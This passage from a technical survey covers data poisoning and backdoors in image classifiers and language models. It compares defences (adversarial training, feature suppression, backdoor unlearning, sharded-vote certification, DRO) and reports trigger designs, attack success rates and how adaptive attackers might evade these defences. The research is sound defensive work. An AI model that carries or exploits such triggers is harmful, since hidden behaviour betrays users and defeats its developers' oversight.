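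An attacker can choose from an enormous number of triggers and behaviours. A classifier with ten labels gives the attacker ten possible targets, but a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can produce roughly 10^470 different responses of about 100 tokens. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) treat these sizes as typical in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Most of the responses are gibberish, but the defender still cannot list the harmful ones.

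Protection may extend beyond the set of changes simulated in training. Training against one kind of change may also help against another, have little effect on it or make the model more vulnerable to it. Experiments on image classifiers have produced examples of each.

### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training can make a backdoor more effective. They stamped a small patch on 5 per cent of the training images, all from one class, and left the labels correct. The patch was 3 pixels wide on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 pixels wide on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then compared ordinary training with standard PGD training.

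| Data set | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Attack success, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 17.2% | 98.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 64.1% | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 3.9% | 55.5% | 65.4% |

The effect also appeared with weaker attacks. When Weng and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 15.2 to 88.9 per cent. With a single-pixel trigger, it raised the rate from 31.1 to 69.8 per cent.

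Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to rely on features that small perturbations cannot erase, and a trigger is such a feature. Suppose the trigger is a patch with a white pixel (255) next to a black one (0). With a budget of 8, the simulated attacker can change these only to 247 and 8, which leaves the patch obvious. The same budget can erase many of the faint textures that an ordinary network uses to recognise the class. An adversarially trained network therefore loses some of its other clues, and the patch becomes more useful by comparison.

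Weng and colleagues support this with maps of how strongly each pixel affects the network's prediction. The adversarially trained network depended more on features that a person would recognise. They also report an apparent exception, a trigger that sets the blue values in a small region to zero. They regard this trigger as a brittle, pixel-level feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent. This may be because removing the blue from a pixel can change its value by far more than 8, so the simulated attacker cannot undo the change even if a person would barely notice it.

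In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), the meta-reviewer suggested that robust networks are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the class label, because they use different features from ordinary networks. On this reading, the experiments are mainly about clean-label triggers and do not establish a general conflict between resisting evasion and resisting backdoors. This narrower reading fits the evidence better. An ordinary network can recognise correctly labelled poisoned images without the patch, and adversarial training removes some of the features it uses to do so. When the labels are wrong, the patch is the only useful clue under either kind of training.

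The NeurIPS reviewers accepted that the effect was real but thought that Weng and colleagues had not properly investigated its cause. One pointed out that poisoning 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 means poisoning half of the target class, which the reviewer considered not very realistic. The same reviewer asked how the figure applied to ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the images.

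Adversarial training also affected how well other defences worked. One filter discards images whose internal activations are unusual for their class. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, only 10.6 per cent of the images the filter discarded were poisoned. Since the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the target class, discarding images from that class at random would have done about as well.

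Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it, worked better on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. After it was used against a complex watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 39.3 per cent of the time in an ordinary network and 1.2 per cent of the time in an adversarially trained one. However, the ordinary network had been trained on wrongly labelled poison and the adversarially trained one on clean-label poison, so the type of training may not explain the whole difference.

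### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) replied that Weng and colleagues had tested too narrow a range of perturbations. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images using several kinds of perturbation. One kind distorts a patch by moving pixels a short distance without changing their colours. The table shows how well this worked against a checkerboard patch, and how well changing pixel values worked against a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into the whole image.

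| Trigger | Perturbation used in training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | None | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Random pixel movements | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Worst-case pixel movements | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Random changes to pixel values | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended picture | Worst-case changes to pixel values, up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

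At similar levels of clean accuracy, training with worst-case perturbations protected far better than training with random ones, but the type of perturbation had to suit the trigger. Training with perturbations that moved pixels still left the blended-image trigger with a success rate of about 80 per cent. Training with perturbations that changed pixel values made the patch trigger more effective up to a budget of 12/255, which fits the findings of Weng and colleagues. At 16/255, the patch almost stopped working, but clean accuracy fell to about 70 per cent.

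Gao and colleagues combined the two perturbations because a defender does not know the trigger. Against seven triggers on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate fell from 97.9 to 5.5 per cent and clean accuracy from 75.9 to 56.2 per cent. A random pattern blended into the images still succeeded 22.9 per cent of the time.

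Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised the poison against an adversarially trained network. It succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, compared with up to 48.7 per cent against ordinary training. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used only changes to pixel values, not the combined defence. They also suspect that the attack failed because its optimisation problem is so hard to solve, so a better optimiser might succeed more often.

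The reply shows that adversarial training does not always strengthen backdoors, but it supports the premise that protection depends on the set of perturbations searched during training. Gao and colleagues chose their two perturbations after learning which triggers each one stopped. Their defence covers the union of two sets, and an attacker could look for a trigger outside both.

### Discarding images whose predictions cannot be flipped

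Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found a way to use the triggers' different strengths. In an ordinary network, a patch trigger is so powerful that small perturbations cannot stop the network from predicting the attacker's class. Whole-image triggers are more fragile. The method, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs (passes through the data).
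2. Perturb each training image by up to 2/255 to try to change the network's prediction, and discard the images that resist.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining images, with a budget of 8/255.

Step 2 removes most of the images with powerful triggers, and step 3 suppresses the fragile triggers that remain. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. In most cases, the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the data.

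| Trigger | Adversarial training alone | Discarding, then ordinary training | Discarding, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Trojan (patch) | 100.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| CLB (patch, clean labels) | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| IAB (stripes that vary by image) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 6.9% |
| Blend (faint picture over the whole image) | 3.4% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
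| SSBA (whole-image pattern) | 7.6% | 100.0% | 4.9% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 3.6% | 98.6% | 3.3% |

The average success rate was 59.2 per cent for adversarial training alone and 3.0 per cent for the full method. Defending against the IAB trigger required both steps. Discarding images reduced the share of the data containing the trigger from 10 to 0.32 per cent. With that share, models still learned the backdoor under ordinary training, but did not learn it reliably under adversarial training.

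The full method averaged 82.9 per cent clean accuracy, compared with more than 93 per cent for ordinary training on the same filtered images. It also discarded about half of the images in an unpoisoned set of traffic signs, although accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than with adversarial training on all of them.

This defence depends less on guessing the trigger's shape than the combined perturbations do, because it places all triggers on one scale, from easy to hard to overcome. An attacker who knew the method could aim for the middle of that scale, with a trigger fragile enough to get past the filter but strong enough to survive adversarial training. Using the method on text would also require defining what counts as a small perturbation.

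### Evidence that backdoors share internal features

In 2026, three groups reported that backdoors in language models can work in similar ways internally even when their triggers look different. This is a serious objection to the claim that protection depends on the simulated attack, because if thousands of triggers act through the same few features, a defender can train against those features without searching for the triggers. BEEAR was already based on a similar assumption, that one trigger shifts the activations in much the same direction for every prompt, but the newer studies compare different triggers and behaviours.

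Iwahana and colleagues, who plant a second backdoor and then train it away, measured the average change that each of two triggers caused in a model's activations. Both triggers made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two strange words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a strange word and a writing style. Iwahana and colleagues caution that some of this similarity may arise because the two backdoors produce similar answers.

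A backdoor may also respond to strings that the attacker never used. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a random string in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then tested the model with the unrelated string "BadMagic". The model failed to refuse 33 per cent of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5 per cent of requests with no trigger. In another test, they planted three backdoors with different types of trigger in the same model. Removing a fourth backdoor, which they had also planted, reduced the success rates of all three to about 3 per cent or less.

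In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for features shared across different behaviours. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They ran a clean and a backdoored copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the same triggered prompts and recorded the ten features that differed most.

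They repeated this for three backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, print a threatening message, or refuse to work without a password. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists, whereas three random lists of ten from the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features would almost never overlap. The overlap could still have come from changes that any fine-tuning produces, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the features affected behaviour. They suppressed one feature at a time while the model processed triggered prompts. The table shows, for two of the five features, how much this reduced the success of four other backdoors.

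| Backdoor | Reduction from suppressing feature 25828 | Reduction from suppressing feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 100% | 44% |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% |

Amplifying a feature could also produce the attacker's behaviour without a trigger. Amplifying one feature caused wrong sentiment labels on 89 per cent of clean prompts and harmful advice on 78 per cent, even though Mahmoud and colleagues had not used these backdoors to find the features. But the best feature to suppress varied between backdoors, so a defender who did not know the backdoor could not tell which to choose.

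They then tried to prevent backdoors by blocking all five features during fine-tuning on poisoned data. On the same Qwen3 model, this cut the success rate of the harmful-advice backdoor from 89.0 to 2.0 per cent and that of the sentiment backdoor from 100.0 to 8.6 per cent. Most results were similar on other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the success rate of the harmful-advice backdoor fell only from 32.3 to 29.2 per cent.

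The features were less useful for detecting triggers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts for one backdoor, then applied it to others. The probability that the classifier would rank a random triggered prompt above a random clean one was between 0.60 and 0.81 across the six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested the shared-mechanism idea more directly. They studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switched the output to French, German, upper case or lower case, made it positive or negative, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words.

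They planted most of the backdoors with 50 steps of further pretraining, in which poisoned texts for each backdoor made up 1 per cent of the data. To remove one, they trained for 20 steps on new data in which 1 per cent of the texts contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. They then tested all eight triggers.

Removing the German backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Training on clean text with no triggers did not suppress it. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose French and German backdoors date from its original pretraining, removing either backdoor also removed the other.

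Removing the other kinds of backdoor had little effect on those that produced a fixed sentence. Their average success rate stayed near 100 per cent on Llama 3.1. Many attackers would want this kind of output. Hu and colleagues' attack on command-line agents, for example, aimed to produce one particular command.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing what each removal does inside the model. Using texts that contain the trigger of backdoor b, they measure how far the activations of each component ℓ move when they remove b, and how far they move when they remove another backdoor b′. Writing these average movements as d_b and d_b′, the distance between the two removals is

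$$\text{distance}(b',b)=\sum_{\ell}\left|d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-d_{b}^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance between the two sets of changes, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.2. If removing the "Bob" backdoor changes them by 0, 0.3 and 0.1, its distance from the French changes is 1.0.

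In the experiments, a smaller distance generally meant that less of the other backdoor survived. The average rank correlation between distance and remaining success was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the four Llama and Qwen models. The distance helps explain the results, but a defender could not use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because measuring it requires the trigger.

The similarity of the triggers is an important limitation. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three uncommon words. The "BadMagic" result also suggests that models can treat strange strings as partly interchangeable. It is unclear how much removing a backdoor with this kind of trigger would weaken one triggered by a natural phrase or a file path.

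### What the shared features change

These studies weaken the claim that there are too many triggers to search. Iwahana and colleagues trained a model on a single strange word, and this removed backdoors triggered by a writing style and a sentence structure. A defence that works only on texts similar to those used in training would not be expected to do this. A defender may therefore be able to cover many triggers at once by working on a model's internal features.

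The studies do less to weaken the claim about target behaviours. Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors that produce fixed sentences survived the removal of other backdoors, and Iwahana and colleagues' method was unreliable when the backdoor planted by the defender had a different aim from the attacker's. Mahmoud and colleagues found features that work across several behaviours, but the results were weaker for some refusals and for backdoors planted by editing weights. A defender still needs some idea of what the attacker wants, or a varied set of known backdoors to search for common features.

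Training on internal features also leaves the worst-case objective limited. The objective then covers a set of internal changes instead of a set of texts, and a backdoor that works through other changes is still outside that set.

A defender who repairs a finished model can choose which backdoor to plant after the attacker has finished, so the attacker cannot prepare for that exact choice. But attackers can read about the general method. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to make a trigger's internal effects unlike those of the defender's backdoor, and Bouger and colleagues raise a similar possibility. None of the three groups reports testing such an attack, so it is unclear whether backdoors must share features or do so only because no attacker has yet tried to avoid it.

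### Guarantees that count poisoned examples

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, avoid guessing what the trigger looks like by assuming a limit on how much of the text it changes. Their method adds random noise to a classifier's parameters and random edits to its input, then takes a vote over many noisy copies. This guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, protection against any trigger that inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps no more than a certain share of the tokens. If that share were 10 per cent and each word were one token, the guarantee would cover the two-word trigger "marble giraffe" in a 20-word question but not in a 10-word one. Covering a change of style that rewrites the whole text would require a far larger limit.

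Ghitu and Wicker instead limit the number of training examples that the attacker adds, removes or alters. The changes can take any form, and the labels can be right or wrong. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token of the response.

Each poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its shard. In the worst case, it takes one vote from the leading token and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the top two tokens, k changes to the data cannot alter the result as long as

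$$V_1-V_2\ \ge\ 2k+1$$

Suppose the company in the toy case splits its 10,000 examples into 500 shards of 20. At worst, the 100 poisoned examples fall into 100 different shards. When a question contains "marble giraffe", the 100 models trained on those shards vote to refuse and the other 400 vote to help. Helping leads by 300 votes, so changing 149 votes could not alter the result. If the attacker inserted at most 149 poisoned examples, the company knows that they did not change the winning token, even without identifying the trigger.

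Changing one token in a response can change everything after it, so the guarantee for the whole response is only as strong as the weakest guarantee for any of its tokens. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful output. This number can be larger, because the attacker has to move enough votes to that output, not just away from the original one.

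They tested this second guarantee on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of the 1-billion-parameter language model OLMo 2 on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the models call a different tool.

The guarantee has drawbacks. Each model learned from only 100 examples, and together the models chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running them in parallel would reduce the delay.

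Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained models of between 1 and 4 billion parameters on preference data split into 20 shards. Their most effective voting method guaranteed that altering one example would leave about the first eight tokens of a response unchanged. With nine altered examples, the guarantee covered only about one token. Voting can still reduce the success of attacks far too large for any guarantee. When an attacker altered 10 per cent of the preference data, voting reduced the highest attack success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent.

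Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems. Their guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so a guarantee for an ordinary question does not cover the same question with a trigger added. The company can calculate a new guarantee when the triggered question arrives, but it cannot know in advance whether the lead will be large enough. The guarantee also covers only the data the defender splits into shards. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, all 500 models could start with the same backdoor and vote for the attacker's answer.

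## Distributionally robust optimisation and the timing of contamination

Unlike the voting guarantees, DRO depends on how badly a model does on each example, because optimising for the worst distribution in the ambiguity set usually means giving more weight to examples with a high loss. This is useful when the difficult examples are clean, but it can strengthen an attack when they are poisoned.

### Three kinds of ambiguity set

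The n training examples define an empirical distribution P̂, in which each example has weight 1/n. The ambiguity set is usually a ball of radius ρ around P̂, and the measure of distance determines what can change within it. With a φ-divergence, only the weights of the existing examples can change. The new weights w_i must add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(n w_i)\le\rho$$

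where φ is a convex function that is zero at 1, so leaving an example at its original weight uses up none of the radius. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, review a result for small radii, which holds when φ is smooth and the losses are bounded:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{\varphi''(1)}\operatorname{Var}_{\hat P}(\ell)}$$

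In distributionally robust optimisation, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus a penalty for uneven losses across examples. It gives more weight to examples with above-average losses and less to the rest.

Another reweighting rule caps each example's weight at 1/(αn), where n is the number of examples and α is a share such as 20 per cent. With that α, the worst case puts all the weight on the fifth of the examples with the highest losses, and the model trains to lower their average loss, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Exponential weighting is a softer rule that makes each weight proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the example's loss. A low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the example with the highest loss, while a high one leaves the weights almost equal.

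A Wasserstein ball allows the examples themselves to move. For a linear classifier with a standard loss such as the logistic loss, and with labels that cannot change, Blanchet and colleagues report that the worst case has a simple form:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\rho\,\|\theta\|_{*}$$

The last term is the radius times the norm of the classifier's weights, where the norm is the dual of the one that measures movement. A common penalty on large weights is therefore a form of DRO. Deep networks have no such formula, so the defender has to search for harmful moves. Limiting how far each example moves, instead of the average movement, gives the ∞-Wasserstein ball used in adversarial training's bound on clean error.

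Group DRO reweights whole groups of examples, which the defender defines in advance. If L_g is the average loss on group g and q_g is its weight, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g}q_g L_g(\theta)\qquad q_g\ge 0,\ \ \sum_g q_g=1$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, so groups with losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 give an objective of 0.9. In practice, training changes the weights gradually by multiplying each q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η is a small step size, and then rescaling. An example can gain weight only if its whole group does.

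### Uses in language model training

Researchers have mostly used DRO on language models to even out performance, not to resist attackers. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) wanted a single model to do well on topics that were rare in its training data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity on new Yelp reviews was 32 for a model trained only on Yelp reviews, and 43 for one trained on 10 per cent reviews and 90 per cent news.

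Their method clusters sentences into ten topics and uses the CVaR rule to train on the topics with the highest loss. It measures each topic's loss relative to a simple baseline model, because otherwise training concentrates on news, which is harder to predict however good the model is. The method lowered perplexity on Yelp reviews by 5.5 points.

When Oren and colleagues applied the rule to individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity exceeded 80. The worst sentences could all be garbled text unlike anything a user would write. This is a warning for defenders, because the worst-case objective pushed the model to fit junk in its data even without an attacker.

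In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to decide how much text to take from each of the 22 sources in The Pile, a pretraining corpus. They first trained a reference model of 280 million parameters, then used group DRO to train a second model of the same size, raising the weight of sources on which its loss was furthest above the reference model's. They used the average weights over that run as the mixture for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on The Pile's default mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

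Changing the mixture also changes how much of it a poisoner controls. Xie and colleagues' weights raised YouTube subtitles from 0.42 to 5.02 per cent of the training mixture and cut GitHub from 4.27 to 1.79 per cent. A poisoner's share of the whole mixture would have grown about twelvefold if their text was in the subtitles and fallen by more than half if it was in GitHub. Comparing losses with a reference model helps to discount text that no model can predict, such as random characters. It would not discount a backdoor that the reference model had learned from the same data, because the reference loss on those examples would be low.

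In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model had recently solved them, regrouping them as it improved. They used a form of exponential weighting, which they show is a softened version of the worst-group objective. On models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9 to 13 per cent higher than with standard reinforcement learning. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies group DRO to social bias, with groups such as sentences that contain gendered language or religious terms.

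### Shifts after training and contamination before it

All these projects assume that the training data are sound and that the model may later face a different mixture. Blanchet and colleagues make this assumption the dividing line between DRO and robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated data. In DRO, the statistician chooses a model first and the environment then changes for the worse, so the statistician minimises a maximum. In robust statistics, the contamination has already happened. The statistician looks for a plausible uncontaminated version of the data and fits the model to that, which means minimising a minimum:

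$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}(\hat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

The set 𝓡(P̂), which Blanchet and colleagues call the rectification set, contains the distributions the data might have come from before contamination. The inner minimum is optimistic because it treats the worst-fitting examples as the contaminated ones.

Data poisoning closely fits the standard contamination models. In Huber's 1964 model, a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution H and the rest from the clean distribution P, so the observed distribution is (1 − ε)P + εH. For the company with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, ε is 0.01. In a stronger model, the attacker can inspect the whole sample and replace any share ε of it.

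The optimistic approach has good theoretical support for simple problems. Kuhn and colleagues note that replacing the worst distribution in a DRO problem with the best one recovers many estimators from robust statistics, and Blanchet and colleagues describe a set of weights that turns the estimate of an average into the median. They also bound the error in estimating the mean of well-behaved data. Part of this error shrinks as the sample grows, but no method can avoid the remaining part, which depends on ε. These results do not automatically carry over to language models. The optimistic objective is usually non-convex even where the DRO version is convex, so training may settle on a poor solution.

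A rectification set can also move examples instead of reweighting them. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that is concave in the distance moved, such as its square root. Moving one example by 100 units adds a penalty of 10, while moving 100 examples by 1 unit each adds 100. The correction with the smallest penalty therefore brings a few distant outliers back and leaves the rest alone. The method fitted a line correctly to simulated data with outliers, whereas a squared-distance penalty pulled clean and contaminated points towards each other.

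A backdoor attack involves both contamination before training, through the poisoned examples, and a shift after it, when customers' questions suddenly contain "marble giraffe". Reweighting cannot deal with this shift, even though DRO is meant for shifts after training. The only examples in the company's data with the phrase are the 100 refusals, and a φ-divergence ball gives no weight to anything absent from the data, so triggered questions with helpful answers lie outside every such ball. Increasing the weight of the examples that do contain the trigger would only strengthen the refusal.

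A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with triggered questions, because it allows clean questions to be changed. If adding the trigger phrase counts as a distance of 2, a radius of 0.02 is enough to add it to one question in a hundred while keeping the helpful answer. The defender would still have to find that phrase among all the others within the same distance.

If the ambiguity set contains the clean distribution, the worst-case bound covers it regardless of when the contamination happened. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) and several other works address distributional uncertainty and training-data contamination together. With reweighting, however, a set large enough to contain the clean distribution also contains distributions with more poison.

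### Ten examples, one of them poisoned

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on nine clean examples and 2.0 on one poisoned example. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.1. Averaging the worst 20 per cent covers two examples, the poisoned one and one of the clean ones, so the poison's weight rises to 0.5. Exponential weighting at a temperature of 1 gives the poison

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+9e^{0.2}}=\frac{7.39}{7.39+10.99}\approx 0.40$$

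Trimming the 10 per cent of examples with the highest loss gives it zero.

The same φ-divergence ball can produce opposite results, depending on whether a method maximises or minimises the loss over it. With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, a radius of 1/18 (about 0.056) is just large enough for the ball to contain the clean distribution, in which the poison has no weight and the other examples have 1/9 each. DRO maximises the average loss over the ball, which gives 0.56 and doubles the poison's weight to 0.2. The optimistic method minimises the average loss, which gives 0.20 and removes the poison.

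The second column of weights in the table reverses the losses, with 0.2 on the poisoned example and 2.0 on each clean one.

| Rule | Poison's weight when its loss is highest | Poison's weight when its loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst case over the φ-divergence ball | 0.20 | 0 |
| Exponential weights, temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 0.50 | 0 |
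| Trim the highest 10% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Trim the lowest 10% | 0.11 | 0 |

In the second case, the rules that strengthened the poison in the first now suppress it. Trimming the highest losses discards an honest example and so slightly increases the poison's influence.

### When the model learns the backdoor first

The second case is common, at least in image classifiers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It also fell faster when the attack was stronger or more of the data was poisoned. Li and colleagues explain that a trigger is a simple, reliable clue to the attacker's label, so the model learns it sooner than it learns to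 recognise ordinary pictures.

Worst-case weighting would give the poison almost no weight after the first few passes, but this would not protect the model, which has already learned the backdoor by then. If later training weakened the backdoor, the loss on the poisoned examples would rise, and so would their weight.

Suppose two finished models both have a loss of 0.2 on each of the nine clean examples. The model without a backdoor has a loss of 2.0 on the poisoned example, while the model that has learned the backdoor has a loss of 0.05 on it. The backdoored model's average loss is 0.185, compared with 0.38 for the other. Averaged over the worst 20 per cent of examples, the losses are 0.2 and 1.1, so worst-case training favours the backdoored model far more strongly. Trimming the highest 10 per cent of losses before averaging gives 0.183 and 0.2, which nearly removes the advantage of learning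 the backdoor but does not reward unlearning it.

Li and colleagues found that discarding the examples with the lowest losses is an unreliable way to remove poisoned data. They trained networks normally for 20 passes on data with a patch trigger and then selected the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss. Of those images, 26 per cent were poisoned on CIFAR-10, 21 per cent on a subset of ImageNet and 89 per cent on a set of traffic signs. By that stage, the networks had learned many clean images just as well. Some poisoned images also keep a high loss, so this method would miss them, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 examples to succeed.

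Their method, anti-backdoor learning, widens the gap before making the selection. For the first 20 passes, it uses the loss

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell\qquad\gamma=0.5$$

If an example's loss falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean examples stay near the threshold, but poisoned examples are so easy to learn that their losses still fall below it. With this change, the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned in each of the three data sets.

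That 1 per cent is only a tenth of the poison. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained a network from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. They therefore used the isolated images to train the backdoor away. They trained for 60 more passes on the full data, then used the last 20 passes to raise the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the others. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. The defence did worst against an attack that combines ordinary features of several images, which still succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time. With no poison in the data, the defence reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

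The method assumes that the attacker wants a strong, easily learned trigger. Li and colleagues accept that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned examples high, but they knew of no way to do so without controlling training, and they left adaptive attacks to later work. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later defences that refine the same idea.

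There is less evidence for language models. Zhang and colleagues' trigger-reconstruction defence used unusually fast learning to find the attacker's label in BERT-base text classifiers. The toy assistant may also learn its 100 poisoned examples unusually fast, which all pair one phrase with one kind of answer. It is less clear whether this happens with poison hidden in pretraining documents, where the model learns a fact from prose and only later learns to act on it.

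### Rare but honest examples

Now suppose the tenth example is a question in Welsh with a correct answer, and the model's loss on it is 2.0 because it has been trained on almost no Welsh. The question gets the same weights as the poisoned example in the first case. Averaging the worst 20 per cent gives it a weight of 0.5, which a company with Welsh customers would want, and trimming removes it. A rule based only on the loss cannot distinguish the Welsh question from the poisoned example.

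Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the effect on image classifiers. They tested Just Train Twice, which trains a deliberately limited model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. It aims to help under-represented groups without needing group labels. In CelebA, a data set of faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group was blond men. An attacker added mislabelled images containing a trigger, equal to 1 per cent of the data.

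The first model misclassified 96.7 per cent of the blond men, 99.9 per cent of the poisoned images and about 10 per cent of the common groups. With the extra weight, the attack succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues removed the poison from the upweighted set by hand but left it in the training data, its success rate fell to 0.3 per cent. The extra weight therefore accounts for almost all of the attack's success.

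The effect was smaller on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images of birds on land or water. The success rate there rose from 0.5 to 20.4 per cent. A second method, GEORGE, clusters the images and applies group DRO to the clusters. It put most of the poison in the same small cluster as the rarest group of clean images, and the success rate rose from 0.4 to 15.8 per cent. For a targeted clean-label attack, the rate rose only from 13.3 to 20 per cent, a difference of one image among 15 targets.

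Removing suspicious examples had the opposite drawback. EPIc, a defence that repeatedly discards images whose gradients are isolated from the others, cut the success rate of the trigger attack on CelebA to 0.1 per cent, but it also discarded most of the images of blond men. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent when the researchers prevented EPIc from discarding rare unpoisoned images. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, was about 94 per cent either way and so would not have revealed the harm.

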